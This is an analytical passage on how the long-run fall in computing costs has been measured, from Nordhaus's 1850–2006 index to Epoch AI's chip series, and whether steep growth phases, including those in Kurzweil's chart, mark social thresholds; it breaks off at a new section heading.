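# Long-run growth in computing price-performance: how it is measured, and whether its steep phases mark social thresholds

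## What is being measured, and what a threshold would be

The price-performance of computing is the amount of computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. It has risen since the era of mechanical calculators, slowly until about 1945 and very fast since. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of earlier estimates, puts the pace since the 1940s at roughly a factor of ten every five years, measured in MIPS (millions of machine instructions per second). At that pace, a dollar buys ten thousand trillion times as much computing power after eighty years. This growth raises the question of whether society changed along with it, and whether it changed abruptly when price-performance grew fastest or when it reached a particular level.

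To measure price-performance one needs a list of machines, a measure of their work, a price for each, and a year whose dollars serve as the unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a recent series for AI chips that shows how these fit together. For each quarter since 2023 it calculates

price-performance = sum of (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × units sold)

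Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise the result. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars to remove the effect of general inflation. A dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

Other choices would give different numbers. In the last quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e offered about 18 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H20, so the average depends heavily on which chips buyers chose. Epoch AI also prices Google's chips near their production cost, because Google did not sell them in those years, while Nvidia's prices include its large margin. The results also depend on how work is measured. AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using the same collection of processor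 prices for both measures, found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to grow as much. FLOP/s counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part.

AI forecasters care about price-performance because it helps determine how large a model a developer can afford to train. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated, partly from comparisons with the human brain, how many operations it might take to train a transformative AI system, and then asked when someone would be able to pay for them. According to Epoch AI's guide to that forecast, known as Bio Anchors, the answer to the second question depends on better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra came close on prices and spending. But she assumed algorithms would improve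 by 30 percent a year when they improved by about 200 percent, and her central date in the 2050s now looks far too late.

Price-performance is one input among several, and lately not the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, chip performance per dollar has grown about a quarter as fast as training computation. Most of the remaining growth in computation comes from using more chips and running them for longer.

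### Growth rates and doubling times

Suppose price-performance is P₁ in year t₁ and P₂ in year t₂. The logarithmic growth rate is

g = ln(P₂ ÷ P₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

and the other common ways of stating growth follow from it:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g ≈ 0.693 ÷ g

years per factor of ten = ln 10 ÷ g ≈ 2.303 ÷ g

yearly growth = eᵍ − 1

Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year corresponds to a logarithmic rate of ln 1.49, or 0.399. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 0.399 gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, and dividing ln 10 (2.303) by 0.399 gives 5.8 years per factor of ten. Some authors prefer the inverse of 5.8, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The table gives the same conversions for a few other rates.

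| Logarithmic rate per year | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1% | 70 years | 231 years |
| 0.347 | 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.399 | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.462 | 59% | 1.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.693 | 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years |

The same improvement gives a different percentage depending on whether it is expressed as a rise in performance per dollar or a fall in the price of a given level of performance. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the price of a given level of performance falls 33 percent a year.

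The formula for g uses only two points. Applied to the first and last quarters of Epoch AI's series, it gives about 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.1 years. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent comes from a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithms of all twelve quarters, with a 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Both rates are averages, so they don't show the steep phase within the series. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, a doubling time of about twelve years, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

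### Logarithmic charts and Moore's law

On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. If the line curves upward, the doubling time is getting shorter, which is called superexponential growth.

The best-known trend in computing comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), by Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. It tracks the number of components, such as transistors and resistors, on the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component, and does not measure computation or price. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to fail in manufacture, so at any time there is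 a number of components that minimizes the cost of each. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, which means that components per dollar would double about every year and a half.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices. That source was running out, with perhaps a factor of four left, so he predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double every two years instead of every year. On a logarithmic chart the line would bend, its slope falling from 0.693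 a year to 0.347.

Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how the meaning of the law changed. By 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips rather than those with the lowest cost per component. In the 1990s many people took the law to mean that computing power at a fixed cost doubles every 18 months, a claim about price-performance that appears in neither of Moore's papers. A doubling time quoted as "Moore's law" may therefore refer to any of several quantities.

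### The mistaken knee

Exponential growth has no point where it suddenly takes off, since it continues at the same percentage every year. On a linear chart, though, it looks nearly flat for years and then seems to turn sharply upward. People often call this apparent turn the "knee" of the curve and look for something that happened at that time.

With a two-year doubling time, ten years contain five doublings, so the value ten years before the end of the chart is 1/32 of the final value, or about 3 percent. On a chart ten centimetres tall, the line at that point is three millimetres above the axis. Almost all of the visible rise falls in the last decade, whether the chart ends in 1980, 2000 or 2026. A longer doubling time puts the apparent turn earlier (about 350 years before the end if the doubling time is 70 years), but its position still depends only on the doubling time and where the chart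 ends.

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7 as the scale expanded. He argued that a knee is just a level that the observer considers high. Estimates of when the world's population explosion began support this, since Modis dated it to about 1950 but noted that some historians put it in the middle of the seventeenth century.

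Kevin Kelly used a similar argument against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts a "singularity", a point in this century beyond which machine intelligence makes the future very hard to foresee. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in the online book The Technium, Kelly pointed out that if a linear chart is extended by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. He concluded that the singularity is meaningless, which goes too far. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the term refers to a horizon that is hard to see past, not a point where anything becomes infinite. Such a horizon does not require a bend in the curve. Water on a steady flame warms smoothly and still boils at a definite temperature. But because the temperature curve has no bend before that point, its shape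 can't be used to predict the boiling point, which has to be found by studying the water itself.

### What "steep" and "threshold" can mean

The word "steep" often causes confusion because it can mean three things. The first is a large absolute increase. If price-performance doubles every two years, the last two years always add as much as all earlier history, so the present is always the steepest period so far. The second is a high growth rate, which is the slope on a logarithmic chart. The third is a growth rate that is itself rising, as when Kurzweil claims in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of progress increases exponentially. Properly speaking, a steep phase is a period when the growth rate is unusually high. Such a phase can come and go, so it can be compared with other periods.

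Exponential growth is not necessarily dramatic. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten gives the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but does not make its owner suddenly rich.

"Threshold" also has several meanings. A trend break is a date at which the fitted growth rate changes by more than chance would explain, and Moore predicted one in his 1975 paper. A curve can also cross a level that somebody considers important, such as an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, without any change in slope. A societal threshold, which is a stronger idea, is a point on the computing curve at which social or economic life changes abruptly because computing has reached that point. The economist William Nordhaus examines a version of it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), where "Singularity"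 means that economic growth rises sharply after information technology crosses some boundary. That hypothesis links a level in computing to a trend break in the economy, and each needs its own evidence.

### What would show that a steep phase changed society

Timing is the easiest thing to check, but also the easiest to abuse. The social change should come after the steep phase begins, with a delay that the proposed cause can explain. If any delay from zero to thirty years is allowed, some important event will always fit. Levels have the same problem, because someone who picks a threshold level after looking at the history, rather than naming it in advance, runs no risk of being wrong.

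A threshold claim should also identify the steps by which cheaper computation leads to the social change, with evidence for them. Felten argues at CITP that such chains usually have sharply diminishing returns. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but its social effect was gradual because each doubling only slightly improves the things people want, such as health or comfort. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially. This pattern makes a sudden jump in performance less likely, but steady improvement could still have a sudden effect when a program passes the human level, because an employer or an opponent may care a great deal about whether it is better than a person.

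Steep phases also have to be compared with slower ones. If similar social changes were just as frequent when computing price-performance grew slowly, the steep phase explains little. This comparison is possible only because the growth rate has varied. If price-performance had doubled steadily every two years since 1945, every social change since then would have coincided with fast growth, and the coincidence would not be evidence of a link between them.

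### How much a fast-growing input can add

The effect must also be large enough to matter. For economic output, the standard tool is the growth contribution:

growth contribution of an input = its share of income × its own growth rate

In competitive markets, firms pay for an input roughly what it adds to output, so if 1 percent of all income goes to an input, a 1 percent increase in its quantity raises output by about 0.01 percent.

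In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, where computers earn 0.5 percent of all income and the stock of computing power grows by 40 percent a year, computers contribute 0.005 × 40, or 0.2 percentage points of growth. Buildings and other machinery, with 30 percent of income and growth of 3 percent a year, contribute 0.9 points. If the 40 percent is a steep phase and computing power previously grew by 20 percent a year, the doubling adds 0.1 points to the economy's growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a few years' data. The formula uses the growth of computing power in use, which depends on how much firms spend as well as how much each dollar buys.

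Real figures for the United States are similar to the invented ones. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, calculated that computing equipment earned 0.6 percent of business income between 1970 and 1992. Its stock grew by 27.6 percent a year, and it contributed 0.16 percentage points of the 2.77 percent annual growth in output. The method assumes that computers bring no benefits beyond what their owners earn from them. When they dropped that assumption and allowed for very large spillovers, the contribution rose to a still modest 0.32 points.

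But income shares change, and in the long run this may matter more than the growth rate. Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs and goods. If replacement is easy, spending shifts toward the fast-improving sector, and its growth makes the whole economy grow faster, perhaps very rapidly. If replacement is hard, the sector's share shrinks as its prices fall, and further improvement eventually stops mattering. Nordhaus found that the second pattern was the usual one across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929.

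The economic effect of business computers, by contrast, increased without faster growth in the stock of equipment. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, computers' share of income tripled, from 0.3 percent in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in 1980–92, and their contribution to growth more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.21 percentage points a year. The stock of computing equipment grew at almost the same rate in both periods.

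## Nordhaus's index of computing costs from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus, who later looked for signs of an economic singularity, compiled the longest record of computing costs. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices on one scale, from a clerk's pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation in constant dollars fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with almost all of the fall after 1945.

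Nordhaus used several measures of performance, each suited to the machines of its time, because an adding machine from 1905 cannot play chess or compress a file, and adding columns of figures is a poor test of a modern computer. He then converted the measures to a common unit. The growth rates depend on those conversions and on prices, which are little better than guesses for some early machines.

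### From pencil and paper to benchmark programs

Nordhaus measures computing speed in multiples of the speed of manual arithmetic. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a speed of one. In a 1909 demonstration by the Burroughs company, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, making the machine about six times as fast. The speed of an abacus depended on its user. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese champion added fifty numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120 seconds. Nordhaus puts the champion at about 4.5 times manual speed, but Japanese licensing exams suggest that a user with the lowest grade of licence was only 10 percent faster than someone using pencil and paper.

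Until about 1944 the main measure is the time a machine takes to add, because nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. Where a machine could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed that its operator added repeatedly. To connect these machines with later ones he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

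The top line is the amount of information, in bits, that the machine handles per instruction. The 6 roughly covers the choice of instruction, since picking one out of 32 takes five bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify one memory location, so doubling the memory adds only one bit. Word length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the machine works with. The bottom line is the average time per instruction in seconds, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Dividing the top line by the bottom line gives bits per second.

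For a clerk calculating by hand, the formula gives almost exactly one, which matches the manual unit. A five-digit number is 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus assumes the clerk has a memory of 3.32 bits, or one decimal digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 bits, and the denominator is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1 seconds. Speed affects the score much more than memory does. A machine that calculates ten times as fast scores ten times as high, but ten times the memory adds only 3.3 bits to the numerator.

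For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus turned to a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966:

computing power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Knight counted the time a computer spends reading data and printing results, which Moravec ignored. Knight also studied what computers actually did, including 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs such as accounting and inventory control. The formula above is a simplified version, and its exact form is uncertain. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the same study, puts the whole fraction under a square root. Doubling the memory therefore raises the result by 41 percent in the earlier version but doubles it in the later one.

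MIPS, the next link in the chain, follows from a computer's internal clock:

MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

A computer whose clock ticks ten million times a second, and which needs five ticks per instruction, runs at 2 million instructions per second (2 MIPS). The weakness of this measure is that one instruction may do a long division while another just copies a number. In practice, MIPS became a comparison with one machine, the VAX 11/780, a 1978 Digital Equipment computer rated by convention at exactly 1 MIPS. Other computers were rated by how much faster than the VAX they ran a short test program called Dhrystone. On Nordhaus's scale, the VAX is about 150 million times as powerful as a clerk.

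From 1993 the index relies on benchmarks from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. These are sets of full programs, including file compression, chess, face recognition and car-crash simulation. SPEC gives every program equal weight, including one that few households would use, a simulation of the forces between quarks.

### The price of a computation

A computer's price is not yet a cost per computation, because the machine works for years. Nordhaus converted prices into something like a rent, with a real interest rate of 10 percent a year, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year:

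capital cost per hour = price × (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2,000

Spread over its hours of use, the purchase price of a $2,000 computer comes to 20 cents an hour. Nordhaus added operating costs, mainly the wages of the people who ran the machine, and divided the total by the number of computations per hour. For a clerk calculating by hand, the only cost is the wage. At one computation per second, a clerk takes 278 hours to do a million computations, which costs $458 in 2006 prices, or about $1.65 an hour. The median machine of 2000–06 did the same work for about a hundred-millionth of a cent.

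These assumptions affect the level of costs more than their growth. The 2002 version used a depreciation rate of 20 percent, which raises the capital cost of every machine by half but leaves the trend almost unchanged. A rate of 10 percent is low for equipment whose replacement becomes 30 or 40 percent cheaper each year. The index therefore probably understates the cost of modern computers relative to the clerk by a factor of two or three, which is a small error in a total improvement of seven-trillion-fold.

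The total improvement depends on the measure. Between 1850 and 2006, raw speed rose by a factor of 2 trillion, computations per constant dollar by 7 trillion, and computations per hour of wages by 73 trillion. The last two differ by a factor of ten because real wages rose about tenfold. Nordhaus is inconsistent about the constant-dollar figure, which his conclusion gives as 2 trillion. He also cautions that such gains did little for the economy as a whole while computers were a tiny share of all capital.

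### Growth by period

To find how fast costs fell in each period, Nordhaus fitted a log-linear spline, a chain of straight lines that join at fixed dates, to the logarithm of cost for 235 machines:

ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + … + b₆ × (years since 1995)

Each "years since" term is zero before its date, and the slope in any period is the sum of the coefficients that apply by then. Before 1945 the slope is −0.006, and the 1945 term adds −0.445. From 1945 to 1955, then, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.451 a year, so cost halved about every year and a half. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted slopes.

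| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Halving time | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | over 100 years | less than 2-fold |
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 1.5 years | 90-fold |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years | 800-fold |

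Among the changes in slope, only the accelerations at 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than chance would produce. Each is more than six times its standard error. The slowdown at 1975 is a little under twice its standard error, and the slowdown after 1995 could well be noise. Nordhaus concludes that costs fell fastest in 1945–55 and 1985–95, but in his regression they fell faster in 1995–2006 than in 1945–55.

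He also estimated the date of the first acceleration from the data, using a Chow test. The test compares one trend line with two separate lines that meet at a given year, and repeating it for different years shows which break fits best. The best fit was 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

The rate for 1945–55 may partly reflect a single jump. The lines in a spline must meet, so a sudden fall in cost shows up as a steeper slope. In the machine-by-machine appendix to the 2002 version, the Harvard Mark I of 1944, which used relays (electrically operated switches), costs nearly as much per computation as a clerk with a pencil. The ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes and began work in 1946, costs less than a two-hundredth as much. From the ENIAC to the IBM 704 of 1956, the cost fell by another factor of 21, or 0.30 a year in logarithmic terms, well below the regression's 0.45.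 Three machines are too few to be sure, but the comparison suggests that the switch to electronics accounted for a good part of the first steep phase.

The timing of the slow period is also uncertain. Nordhaus also took the median machine of each decade and calculated how fast cost fell between decades. It fell by 0.43 a year from the 1950s to the 1960s, by 0.31 from the 1960s to the 1970s, by 0.29 from the 1970s to the 1980s, and then by 0.74. This slowdown is longer and milder than the one in the regression, which falls almost entirely between 1975 and 1985. Nordhaus's 2002 regression instead shows slow improvement from 1960 to 1980 and an acceleration in 1980.

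Much of this disagreement probably comes from the years in which each regression allowed the slope to change. The 2002 regression allowed changes in 1940, 1950 and so on, and the later one in 1945, 1955 and so on, so neither could place a change in any other year. The second steep phase may therefore have begun at any point in the first half of the 1980s. Nordhaus wrote that he could not determine when or why the slowdown happened.

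The 1950s figure in the decade comparison is almost certainly wrong. The study lists the median cost of a million computations as $25.70 in the 1940s and $76.40 in the 1950s, a threefold rise, but its table of growth rates shows costs falling by 0.39 a year between those decades. A 1950s cost of 76.4 cents would agree with the growth rates into and out of that decade, so the printed figure's exponent has probably lost its minus sign.

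### How reliable the index is

Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese collected figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size at one end of the period from 1850 to 1945 would change the growth rate by 1.2 percentage points a year, twice the estimated rate of 0.6 percent. It is therefore unknown whether computing became slightly cheaper in those years or did not change at all. The break around 1944 is much more certain, because no plausible error of this kind could explain a rise in growth from 1 or 2 percent a year to 45 percent.

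The prices are also unreliable. In the notes to the 2002 version, the estimated cost of the EDSAC, built at Cambridge in 1949, ranges from £2,500 to $1 million, and the appendix uses Moravec's figure of $100,000. For the Zuse Z1, a German machine of 1938, the price is the cost of building a replica in the 1980s. Even for a well-known commercial machine like the VAX 11/780, one source gives a price about twice the one in the appendix. When costs halve every year and a half, a twofold error moves a machine by a year and a half along the trend. A few such errors have little effect on an average over decades but could easily distort a comparison between neighbouring years.

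The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Nordhaus compared two sets of office software tests on the same 30 personal computers, released between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per constant dollar rose 24 percent a year on WorldBench and 38 percent a year on SYSmark98, which means doubling times of 2.9 and 1.8 years. He asked the publishers why the results differed and got no explanation. However, the data span only eleven months and each rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the comparison can establish little.

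In a longer and more informative comparison, from 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 52 percent a year on WorldBench and 62 percent on Nordhaus's index, with standard errors of two or three percentage points. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. Nordhaus's index therefore seems to overstate how quickly computing for ordinary office work became cheaper, though by either measure the cost took less than a year and a half to halve.

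Linking the different measures could also have introduced errors, which might add up over a trillionfold range. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague, Ray Fair, time simple arithmetic on a Dell personal computer. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. According to the study, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. However, the printed times and formula yield about 150 billion, so the two methods agree less closely than the study reports. Even a threefold error, spread over a century and a half, would change the growth rate by less than one percentage point a year.

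This check covers only arithmetic, so it can't test whether the index captures the value of tasks that early computers could not do at all. Because of such tasks, Nordhaus believes the true cost of computing has fallen even faster than he reports. But government price indexes for computers fall much more slowly than his.

The index also depends on which machines are included. Nordhaus concentrated on ordinary computers and left out recent supercomputers, which would have shown higher costs per unit of performance. IBM's Blue Horizon, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell personal computer. A series that switched from supercomputers to personal computers would therefore show growth that no buyer experienced.

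### Why agreement between studies is weak evidence

Other estimates of long-run growth are close to Nordhaus's, but most of them draw on the same two lists of machines, one by Moravec and the other by John McCallum, who collected computer prices and performance figures and published them online.

Nordhaus's 2002 appendix gives the source of each performance figure. Of its 187 machines, 89 have Moravec's exact figure, and another 19 have McCallum's. Nordhaus relied on this data most for the years of fastest growth, since Moravec supplied the figures for 43 of the 62 machines dated 1985 to 1995. Nordhaus found that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, and he set out to check all of it against original sources. The 2007 study uses more machines and relies on McCallum's list for computers up to 2003.

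Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended an earlier dataset to 2014 and found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since 1940, the same pace that AI Impacts derives from an early version of Nordhaus's study. But AI Impacts found that the dataset they extended, by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, also comes largely from Moravec, so the two estimates would tend to agree even if Moravec's data were wrong.

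Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew by a factor of ten every 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), a doubling time of 1.7 years. This is somewhat better support for the long-run rate, because their processor prices came from McCallum's list, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's. They also found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up to a factor of ten every 3.5 years. Nordhaus found much the same pattern, but he also used McCallum's data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

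Their slower figure, for FLOP/s per dollar, is 7.7 years for a tenfold increase, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. This corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 years. They measured FLOP/s with LINPACK, a program that solves systems of linear equations. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably not just noise in the data. Over the sixty years after 1945, the difference would compound to a factor of almost a thousand.

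The studies disagree most about the years before 1940, even where they share a source. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, price-performance rose by 2.4 orders of magnitude in 48 years, or about 11 percent a year in logarithmic terms, while early versions of Nordhaus's study show a slight decline. If the higher figure is right, the growth rate rose roughly fourfold in the 1940s, which is still a large increase but not a jump from near-stagnation.

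AI Impacts also noticed that cost levels in a chart from an early version of Nordhaus's paper differ from those of Moravec and others by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected a mislabelled axis. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) repeats the warning for the underlying data and does not resolve the cause. An error by a constant factor would not affect growth rates. But anyone who used those numbers to find the year in which a dollar bought a given amount of computation could be wrong by 35 years, assuming price-performance improves tenfold every five years.

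### The record after 2006

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a working paper from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge, continued the record to 2022. They kept Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use, but used the price of the central processor (CPU) alone instead of the whole computer. The two series can't simply be joined, because the processor is only part of a computer's price. In Nordhaus's example, a Dell computer from late 2005 cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218.

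Coyle and Hampton measured performance using three generations of SPEC benchmarks, which they linked through computers that had scores on two of them. One Cisco server, for example, scored 9.86 on a 2017 test and 83 on its 2006 predecessor, so they multiplied all 2017 scores on that test by 83 ÷ 9.86, or about 8.4. Each link depends on only one or two machines, and SPEC warns that no general formula converts one generation's scores into another's.

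SPEC reports "speed", the time a computer needs for one task, and "rate", the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Each has a version for whole-number arithmetic and one for floating-point arithmetic. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could make chips run faster without overheating them. When power use stopped falling in proportion to size, they put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores greatly improve a computer's "rate" but often do very little for its "speed".

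The paper states growth in base-10 logarithms, which have to be multiplied by 2.303 for comparison with Nordhaus's rates. Its average of 19.5 percent a year for 2000–05 is thus 45 percent in his terms. Halving times avoid the confusion:

| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Whole numbers, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years (uncertain) |
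| Floating point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Average of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

On average, the cost of computation on CPUs fell about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022. The fall was almost a thousandfold by the rate measures but little more than tenfold by the speed measures, so how much a user gained depends heavily on whether their work can be split among many cores.

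According to the paper's abstract, the decline in costs slowed after the mid-2010s "but not earlier". This does not fit the table, where the average rate of decline more than halves in 2005, a slowdown that Coyle and Hampton call statistically significant on three of the four measures. The claim fits better with a robustness check in which they moved the dates where the slope can change to 2006, 2013 and 2017. The average halving time is then 2.0 years before 2006 and 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013. Costs stop falling between 2013 and 2017, and afterwards they halve every 4.7 years. With the original dates, the decline instead appears to slow steadily.

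CPUs also account for a shrinking share of computing. When Coyle and Hampton added graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, they had no data on how much of the world's computation ran on them, so they tried different assumptions. All the resulting series stay close to the CPU series until 2015. After that, the combined cost halves every 16 years if the GPU share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent a year, but every 3.6 years if it grew by 30 percent a year. With shares taken from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, the halving time is about five years.

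## Kurzweil's chart and the dispute over whether growth is speeding up

In Nordhaus's index, computing costs fell quickly after 1945, then more slowly, then quickly again. Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000, the best-known picture of the same history, has no slow period and bends steadily upward through the whole twentieth century. If growth speeds up in steps, researchers looking for social thresholds can check for social change at the date of each step, but if it speeds up smoothly, no date stands out and a threshold can only be a level that somebody picks.

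### Forty-nine famous machines

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 "famous calculators and computers". They range from the machines of the 1890 US census, through relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines, to personal computers built from integrated circuits. He treats these as five "paradigms", each of which improves until it nears its limits and another takes over. Moore's law describes only the fifth, integrated circuits. The points curve upward on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil gives doubling times of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

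Moravec, whose machine data Nordhaus also used, had already seen the same bend and described the curve as faster than exponential. In *ROBOT* (1998), he wrote that the speed of calculation rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which implies a doubling time of four years in the first period and two in the second.

Kurzweil's chart is not independent evidence for that reading. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists the sources for the chart in his 2005 book, which include Moravec's list of processors and one of Moravec's books, along with magazine articles, histories of computing and hobbyists' timelines. *Exponential Growth of Computing* lists the same sources for a version that extends the curve through the twenty-first century. Neither list links a source to a machine or gives a rule for choosing machines. Fame would be a poor rule, since some machines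 became famous for being cheap and fast and others for reasons unrelated to cost. One of Kurzweil's examples, a British wartime codebreaking machine, was never sold, so its price can only be an estimate.

The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has kept the chart up to date, uses a clearer rule. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), each dot represents the best price-performance of its day. Jurvetson's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) adds that the chart omits thousands of machines that fell short of the best, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years.

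A frontier is a reasonable way to show how much computation the best-informed buyer could get, but it can hide a slowdown, because a technology drops off the chart when it stops setting records. The missing Intel chips belong to the class of processors whose slowdown Coyle and Hampton measured. The newest dots are neural-network chips, which do a narrower range of work than the computers before them. A frontier also tends to exaggerate growth when the early record is thin, because the best of a thousand recent chips will usually exceed the average for its time by more than the best of a handful of early calculators did.

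### The formula behind the curve

Kurzweil published an equation for the curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the same book:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the result is 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or one every 28 hours. In 2000 the inner power equals 3.4, and the result is about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the curve in each year.

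| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 years |

The growth rate increases by about 1.2 percent a year and doubles every 57 years. Kurzweil calls this pattern double exponential growth. The curve reaches 10¹⁶, his estimate for a human brain, in 2023.

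He also offers a theory of why growth should speed up. Suppose that the power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the power of computers. Knowledge then grows exponentially at a constant rate, which is not enough to bend the curve. So Kurzweil adds a further assumption, that the resources spent on computing also grow exponentially:

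yearly increase in knowledge = constant × resources × knowledge

Dividing both sides by knowledge gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is proportional to resources. If resources grow by 5 percent a year, that growth rate must also rise by 5 percent a year.

This prediction does not fit Kurzweil's own curve. The curve's growth rate rises by 1.2 percent a year, so resources should have grown by 1.2 percent a year too. The appendix puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that rate of growth, they would have been roughly half a trillion dollars in 1950, when the computer industry had barely begun. The theory could still hold if each extra dollar adds much less knowledge than the one before, but Kurzweil's equations do not include this effect. The double exponential is therefore a curve he fitted to data, with little support from his theory.

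### Gray's three lines

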